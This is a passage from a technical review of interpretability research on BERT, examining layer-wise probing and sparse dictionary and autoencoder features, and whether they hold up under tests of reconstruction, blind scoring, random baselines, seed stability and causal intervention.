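A pattern could develop late because it is abstract or because the words that form it are far apart. To separate these explanations, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, sorted the examples for seven probing tasks in BERT-base by the number of tokens between the first and last word that the task involves. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relation classification, the expected layer rose as they included examples that spanned more tokens.

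This is the best independent support for the idea that BERT handles long-range patterns in later layers, though it undermines the ranking of tasks by type. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than name recognition in every range of lengths. But if the test contains dependencies of nine or more tokens and names of three to five tokens, dependencies seem to come later. By choosing lengths for each task, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different orders for the same seven tasks.

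The same control would work for the repetition factor. Someone could write passages in which a phrase recurs after 5, 20 or 40 words and record factor 297's coefficient at each layer. If the coefficient became strong at higher layers when the gap was wider, distance would explain why the factor appears only in later layers. If the layer stayed the same, the cause would be something else, such as the need to compare vectors that already contain some context.

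*Derivational Probing* (2025) compared small and large structures within each of 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia. It used a probe that recovers a sentence's grammatical tree from the distances between BERT's vectors. In "The concert caused a major stir", the links inside "a major stir" are local, while those joining *caused* to *concert* and *stir* form the overall structure. The overall structure had the highest expected layer in both BERT-base and BERT-large, and in all four sentence types. This is good evidence that BERT assembles phrases before clauses, which resembles the way factor 13 develops. The comparison doesn't control for distance, however, and links to the main verb tend to span more words than links inside a phrase. Single-clause sentences also provide no evidence about long passages.

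### Evidence without a probe

Penn, a co-author of the 2022 critique, has since found evidence for an order without relying on a trained classifier. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026) measures the angle between one word's vector and every other vector in a text. If the angle predicts the lengths of the other vectors, the paper calls the word a magnet. Vectors pointing in a similar direction to the magnet's are shorter if it is repelling and longer if it is attracting. The magnet's strength is the $R^2$ of the regression, the share of the variation in length that the angle explains.

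In 100 paragraphs and five models, including BERT, GPT-2 and a three-billion-parameter Llama, the repelling magnets in early layers were overwhelmingly function words such as *the* and *was*. The correlation between a word's type and its magnet strength reached 0.8, then fell in deeper layers. Towards the top of BERT, most strong magnets were attracting ones. Liu and colleagues also trained versions of BERT to tag parts of speech and to classify sentiment, then replaced strong magnets with vectors of zeros. Removing the early repelling magnets cut tagging accuracy from 91% to under 10% but had little effect on sentiment classification. Removing the late attracting magnets hurt sentiment classification but had little effect on tagging.

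An intervention like this is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it changes both the layer and the words removed. The early magnets are mostly function words, which a tagger has to label but which matter little for judging sentiment. The late ones include words such as *amazing*, which matter far more to sentiment. The difference may therefore come from the choice of words as well as from the layer. Removing the same words at both depths would separate the two effects.

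Features in the last layers may belong to none of Yun and colleagues' levels. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports that autoencoder features active on a large share of words changed from structural in the early layers to semantic in the middle, and then to signals related to the model's output in the last layers. BERT's top layers also prepare the prediction of the masked word pieces, so some factors there could represent the likely answer instead of a pattern in the text. Yun and colleagues publish detailed examples only up to layer 10 of 12.

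## What the studies did not test

Yun and colleagues' central hypothesis is that each of BERT's vectors is a sparse sum of meaningful factors. Establishing this requires showing that the sum comes close to the real vector, that most factors mean something, that a second training run would find the same factors, and that BERT uses them. The studies from 2019 to 2021 tested very little of this. Berend judged sparse codes by word-sense scores, as did Sobroza and colleagues, and Yun and colleagues judged theirs mostly by reading examples. Researchers have since run the missing tests on newer language models, and a few of them on BERT.

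### How much of the vector the code keeps

Yun and colleagues assume that the part of a vector their code misses is small, but they don't report its size. The usual measure today is the fraction of variance unexplained. For a vector $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, it is

$$\frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}.$$

On average, it is 0 for perfect reconstructions and 1 if the program just returns the average vector for every word.

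A small missing part can still matter to the model. Researchers therefore also replace a layer's vectors with their reconstructions, let the model finish its computation, and measure how much worse its predictions become. Lawson and colleagues did both for their shared dictionaries, with 32 active features per vector. Their measure of prediction is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, an increase of 0.432 multiplies the typical probability by $e^{-0.432} \approx 0.65$:

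| Model | Variance unexplained | Increase in loss | Probability of the correct token, relative to the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.093 | 0.759 | 47% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.106 | 0.432 | 65% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.210 | 1.483 | 23% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.299 | 0.347 | 71% |

A dictionary's unexplained variance doesn't closely track the damage it does to a model's predictions. The dictionary for Llama leaves three times as much variance unexplained as the one for GPT-2 small, but does less than half the damage to the predictions. With the tuned lens, the unexplained variance for Pythia-410M fell from 0.081 to 0.073 while the increase in loss doubled, from 0.414 to 0.827. So even if Yun and colleagues had reported a low reconstruction error, it would not have shown that their factors keep the information BERT uses to make predictions.

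The prediction test would have been easy to run on BERT, which was already trained to predict masked word pieces. The test would mask some pieces, replace the vectors at layer 8 with $\Phi\alpha$, and count how many of the masked pieces BERT still predicts correctly. The result for GPT-2 small, whose vectors also have 768 numbers, suggests that the loss of accuracy could be considerable. Lawson and colleagues got that result even with a dictionary of 49,152 features, probably far more than Yun and colleagues used.

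Berend's scores are indirect evidence of what information sparse codes keep. Codes with roughly 15 to 50 active coefficients identified word senses better than the full vectors did, so they must keep much of the information about senses. But they could have lost a great deal that the test did not measure, such as a word's position in the sentence.

### Whether a typical factor means anything

In their 2021 paper, Yun and colleagues give examples for a few dozen factors they selected, and they also built an interactive website. They call the factors "relatively reliable" but don't report what share they couldn't interpret. Zhang and colleagues estimated that share at somewhat under 10% for static vectors, but the people who made the estimate knew they were looking at dictionary vectors and hoped to find meanings in them.

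A fairer test draws factors at random and mixes them with something else, so that the judge doesn't know which is which. In a 2023 test of this kind by Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, a person rated features and single neurons from a one-layer language model, and the features scored much higher. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used automated scoring to compare learned features with directions from other methods, and the features again scored higher. Both results favour dictionaries over the alternatives, but they don't imply that most features in a dictionary have a clear meaning.

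Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored every feature in a dictionary instead of a selection. They trained autoencoders with 32,768 features on the sixth feed-forward network of Pythia-160M and had a language model write an explanation for each feature. A language model then tried to use each explanation to tell 100 texts that activate the feature from 100 that don't. The average score was 0.72, and random guessing would score about 0.5. A quarter of the explanations scored below 0.62 and only a quarter above 0.8.

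Some of the examples they print score much better. An explanation about adverbs of frequency, such as *often*, scored 0.94 in one run and 0.99 in another, and one about percent symbols scored 0.95 and 0.97. They say they chose these two for their high scores. A paper that printed only such features would make the dictionary look much better than it is. The 2021 paper may have this problem, because nobody knows how its examples compare with the rest of its features.

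### What a network that has learned nothing would show

Even a blind rating leaves open where the meaning comes from. Text is full of regularities, and a dictionary could pick them up from the input without the model having learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several altered versions of the same models:

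- In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals.
- In another, they did the same but kept the trained input and output vectors for each token.
- A third was the model as it stood before training began.
- As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random input vector every time it occurred, so that *dog* had no consistent representation.

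The researchers drew 100 features at random from each autoencoder and had a language model explain them. To score an explanation, they asked the model whether marked tokens in some texts were the ones that activate the feature. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained network. The control scored close to chance. Reconstruction errors were also broadly similar for the trained and random networks.

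The random networks scored lower in the smaller models. Their relatively low scores for Pythia-70M fit Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess games in which sparse autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from a trained transformer than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts are already sparse in the input. A word such as *serendipitous* is rare and has a meaning, so a direction that responds to it will look meaningful even if the network only passes the word along. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

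One measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. For each feature, Heap and colleagues computed what share $p_t$ of its total activation falls on each token $t$ in its top examples, and then the entropy of those shares:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

In bits, the entropy is 0 if all of a feature's activation is on one token, 1 if it is split evenly between two tokens, and 3 if it is split evenly among eight. In the trained models, the entropy increased from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the random models, it tended to be low and did not increase with depth, because many features responded to only one or a few tokens.

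All fifteen of factor 30's printed examples at layer 4 are on the word *left*, so their entropy is 0, and by this measure the factor looks no different from a feature of a random network. The factors for *park* and *light* are similar, and since they mix several meanings of their words, they don't require a trained network. Factor 47, which responds to both *plant* and *tree*, would be harder to get from random weights, because the two words have little in common except their meaning.

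Some of Yun and colleagues' other results probably would not appear in a BERT with random weights. Random attention weights would mix some information about the neighbouring words into the vector for *left*, but one direction would be unlikely to separate the verb from the other uses with 97% precision. Random weights also seem unlikely to produce a factor whose top examples change from assorted brackets at layer 6 to unit conversions at layer 10. The smooth importance curves, however, might appear without training. Skip connections exist before training, so neighbouring layers of a random network may also have similar vectors, which would make a factor's strength change gradually.

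Berend's test has a partial baseline, which always chooses a word's most frequent sense. It scores 65.2, about ten points less than the sparse codes, so the codes must contain more than the word itself. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from BERT's training, because even an untrained network would mix in some information about nearby words, which can help identify a sense.

### Whether a second run finds the same factors

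Training a dictionary starts from random numbers, and the joint problem of finding codes and dictionary vectors has many local optima, so different runs may produce different factors. Yun and colleagues refer to their factors by number, as if the set were fixed, but they don't report a second run.

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they matched features across the two dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest average similarity. Each feature has an encoder vector, for detecting it, and a decoder vector, for rebuilding the model's vector from it. They paired the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors separately, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity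 of at least 0.7.

For Pythia-160M, the two runs shared 42% of their features. With nine runs, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the other eight. Two runs of a larger dictionary, with about 131,000 features and trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

Features that appear in only one run are often interpretable. In one run, a feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87. The feature paired with it in the other run responded to short strings of characters inside longer words, and their similarity was 0.10. Someone who had trained only the second dictionary might have concluded that Pythia doesn't represent such citations. Yun and colleagues' more surprising factors could be just as accidental. Another run on BERT might produce some other strange pattern instead of a factor for unit conversions.

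Several differences make it hard to apply these percentages to BERT. Autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, like the one Yun and colleagues used, shared more features between runs than TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features per vector. Smaller dictionaries also overlapped more. Earlier experiments with GPT-2 used both an L1 penalty and smaller dictionaries, and their runs shared over 90% of features. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) likewise reports that its training runs were robust to the random seed, which determined both the choice of text and the starting weights.

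On the other hand, longer training increased the overlap, and Yun and colleagues trained on only 40 million vectors, whereas Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens. (The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because FISTA finds a nearly exact code for each vector, while an autoencoder has to learn to do so.) In GPT-2, features of the full layer output, which Yun and colleagues used, also overlapped less than features of the feed-forward network. A second BERT dictionary would probably share many factors with the first, but how many is unknown.

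A feature without a partner may also belong to a small subspace that both runs found but divided into different features. Suppose one dictionary has two features in a plane, at 0° and 100°, and another dictionary has two in the same plane, at 50° and 150°. The closest features from different dictionaries are 50° apart, a cosine similarity of 0.64, so none of the four counts as shared, even though each dictionary's two features span the same plane. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that many unstable features are of this kind.

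They also found that stable features carry most of the signal that matters for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features each have little effect, and most respond to the surface form of rare text. If this holds for BERT, a rerun would probably find the most important factors again. But Yun and colleagues weighted their training so that rare word pieces count as much as common ones, which may have produced more unstable factors.

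Berend's results depend less on the particular dictionary. Dictionaries of 1,500, 2,000 and 3,000 vectors gave about the same scores, so the sense information does not seem to depend on which vectors a run happens to find. One would expect this from a method that adds up evidence over the whole code. The similar scores provide little evidence about whether any single dictionary vector would reappear in another run.

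### Whether the model uses the factors

None of the three main studies changed a code and watched what happened to the model. Yun and colleagues' use of LIME goes in the other direction, since it masks words and records the effect on a factor. That shows what activates the factor. Finding out what the factor does once it is active requires an intervention inside the network. The simplest one deletes factor $c$ from a vector,

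$$x' = x - \alpha_c \Phi_c,$$

and lets the remaining layers run on $x'$. For factor 30, one could delete it from *left* at layer 4 in a sentence with a masked word nearby, and see whether BERT's guesses shift towards words that would fit the direction.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) deleted the features at layer 8 of GPT-2 small one at a time and recorded the change in every token's score. It subtracted the median change, because adding the same amount to every score does not change the probabilities. Features had more specific effects, concentrated on fewer tokens, when the dictionary allowed more active features per vector, but this trend reversed at 512 active features, close to the vectors' 768 dimensions. The features of a very sparse code therefore do not necessarily have specific effects. Yun and colleagues chose their penalty without a test of this kind, so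 their factors could be too sparse or not sparse enough.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports an earlier experiment on one behaviour. A language model that reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave" should continue with a phrase that mentions Mary. The cause of this continuation could be located more precisely with the learned features than with earlier ways of dividing up the vectors.

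The largest test concerns features that respond to a single token, the closest equivalent of Yun and colleagues' word-level factors. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* analysed 3.9 million features from six models. Deleting a single-token feature lowered the model's score for that token in 178 of 208 combinations of autoencoder and layer. Deletions in early layers mostly disrupted later layers, while deletions in late layers changed the output directly.

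However, the effect of deleting a feature depended on how the dictionary had been trained. With LlamaScope, a public collection of autoencoders, the token's rank among the model's predictions stayed within a factor of two of its original value in 96% to 98% of cases. For example, a token in third place would drop no lower than sixth. Deleting features from other collections had larger effects. A deletion can therefore have little effect either because the model doesn't need the information or because the dictionary spread it over several features. An intervention on a single transformer factor would likewise test the dictionary as well as BERT.

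### Which part of a layer produces a factor

Yun and colleagues take their vectors from the end of a layer, after both attention and the feed-forward network have added their outputs. If a factor gets stronger at layer 6, either could be the cause.

The repetition factor depends on attention, because only attention moves information between positions. The feed-forward network could not detect by itself that a phrase has occurred before. Attention at some layer must compare the two occurrences, or at least bring information about them together. Yun and colleagues leave how it does this to future research.

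Later researchers have studied the parts of a layer separately. Minegishi and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on the attention output, the feed-forward output and the full output of the same layer of GPT-2 small, and the autoencoders captured different features. Another tool, the transcoder, learns to predict a feed-forward network's output from that network's input through a sparse code, whereas an autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input. A transcoder's features therefore describe what the network computes, and a researcher can trace which inputs activate a feature.

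Yun and colleagues did not examine the neurons inside BERT's feed-forward networks, which might have given them a simpler way to identify some of the patterns they found with a learned dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) disputes the common belief that such neurons are too hard to interpret for tracing a network's computations. This doesn't directly contradict Yun and colleagues, who found no meaning in the 768 individual numbers of BERT's layer outputs, because those numbers are not feed-forward neurons.

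### Later dictionaries for BERT and RoBERTa

Two later studies trained sparse autoencoders on BERT-type models, but neither repeated the 2021 experiment. In *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers*, Nadipalli (2025) studied how fine-tuning changes the same version of BERT-base that Yun and colleagues used. Nadipalli trained autoencoders with 1,024 features on layers 3, 6 and 12, before and after fine-tuning the model to classify film reviews, reviews of the Spotify app, and news headlines.

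At layer 3 of the original model, the features responded mostly to prepositions, articles and other structural words. After fine-tuning on film reviews, they responded to words such as *cast*, *plot* and *director*. Nadipalli concludes that early layers keep general representations, middle layers are a transition and late layers specialise in the task. The claim about early layers fits the change at layer 3 rather badly. It is based more on a separate comparison of average vectors, which fine-tuning left almost unchanged in the early layers.

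Nadipalli's results are weak evidence for or against Yun and colleagues' factors. Nadipalli interpreted only three of the 1,024 features in each dictionary, the ones whose activation varied most, and these are likely to include a feature for common words. The texts had no punctuation, so a factor for conversions in brackets could not have appeared. The description of the autoencoder is also puzzling, because its decoder has 1,024 outputs but BERT's vectors have 768 numbers.

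Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, came closer to an intervention. They fine-tuned BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on three classification tasks. In each text, they found the token that contributed most to the model's decision and removed the directions of that token's most active features from the vector for the whole text. They then measured how well a small classifier, or probe, still worked on what was left. One autoencoder learned to reproduce layer 8, and another learned to predict layer 12 from layer 8. Garg and colleagues' own method also predicts layer 12, but represents each token by a single vector from a codebook, a more extreme version of the discrete codes that Sobroza and colleagues used. These are the probe's accuracies in percent, with the starting values worked out from the reported drops:

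| Model and task | Before | Autoencoder, layer 8 | Autoencoder, layers 8 to 12 | Garg and colleagues' codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 82.5 | 73.7 | 46.6 | 53.1 |
| BERT, toxic comments | 90.0 | 90.0 | 83.4 | 73.7 |
| BERT, news topics | 74.6 | 26.6 | 33.4 | 64.9 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 87.7 | 22.2 | 43.6 | 5.9 |
| RoBERTa, toxic comments | 91.2 | 91.9 | 91.7 | 61.3 |
| RoBERTa, news topics | 72.8 | 13.3 | 32.8 | 9.9 |

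Removing the autoencoder's directions greatly lowers accuracy in some tasks and not at all in others. For toxic comments, removing the layer 8 directions did not change BERT's accuracy and slightly raised RoBERTa's. Garg and colleagues report that their method does best overall, but on BERT an autoencoder lowered accuracy more than their method did in two of the three tasks.

Film reviews are either positive or negative, so a probe with no information about them should be right about half the time. The lowest accuracies, 22% and 6%, mean that the probe is consistently wrong, so removing the directions must have pushed the vectors towards the opposite class. These accuracies show that the directions are related to the task, but they overstate how much information the directions contain. The experiment also doesn't show that BERT itself uses these directions, because the probe is separate from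 BERT and the altered vector isn't run through BERT's remaining layers.

### In defence of the original studies

Yun and colleagues could reply that they never promised most of this. They offer dictionary learning as a "simple tool" for visualising a transformer, to supplement probing, and such a tool is useful even if some of the patterns it suggests are wrong. Paulo and Belrose recommend a similar attitude to modern dictionaries. They see a set of features as a useful way of dividing up the space, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

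Some tests would also have been difficult in 2021. Labelling thousands of factors automatically takes a capable language model, and the early methods for this date from 2023. Other tests would have been easy. The reconstruction error is part of what the training minimises, so the program could have printed it. A second run, or a run on a BERT with random weights, would have taken about two more days on one consumer graphics card.

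Yun and colleagues also make claims about how BERT works. They write that factor 30 confirms that disambiguation happens in the early part of the network, and that their experiments verify the running-sum picture. These claims need tests that a visualisation tool would not need.

Berend has a stronger defence against the objection that the interpretations merely sound convincing, because the sparse codes were tested against dense vectors and could have scored lower. They scored higher on 7,253 words and in most of 17 other languages. But the score measures what a program with access to sense labels can get out of the codes, and BERT might never use that information when it fills in a masked word.
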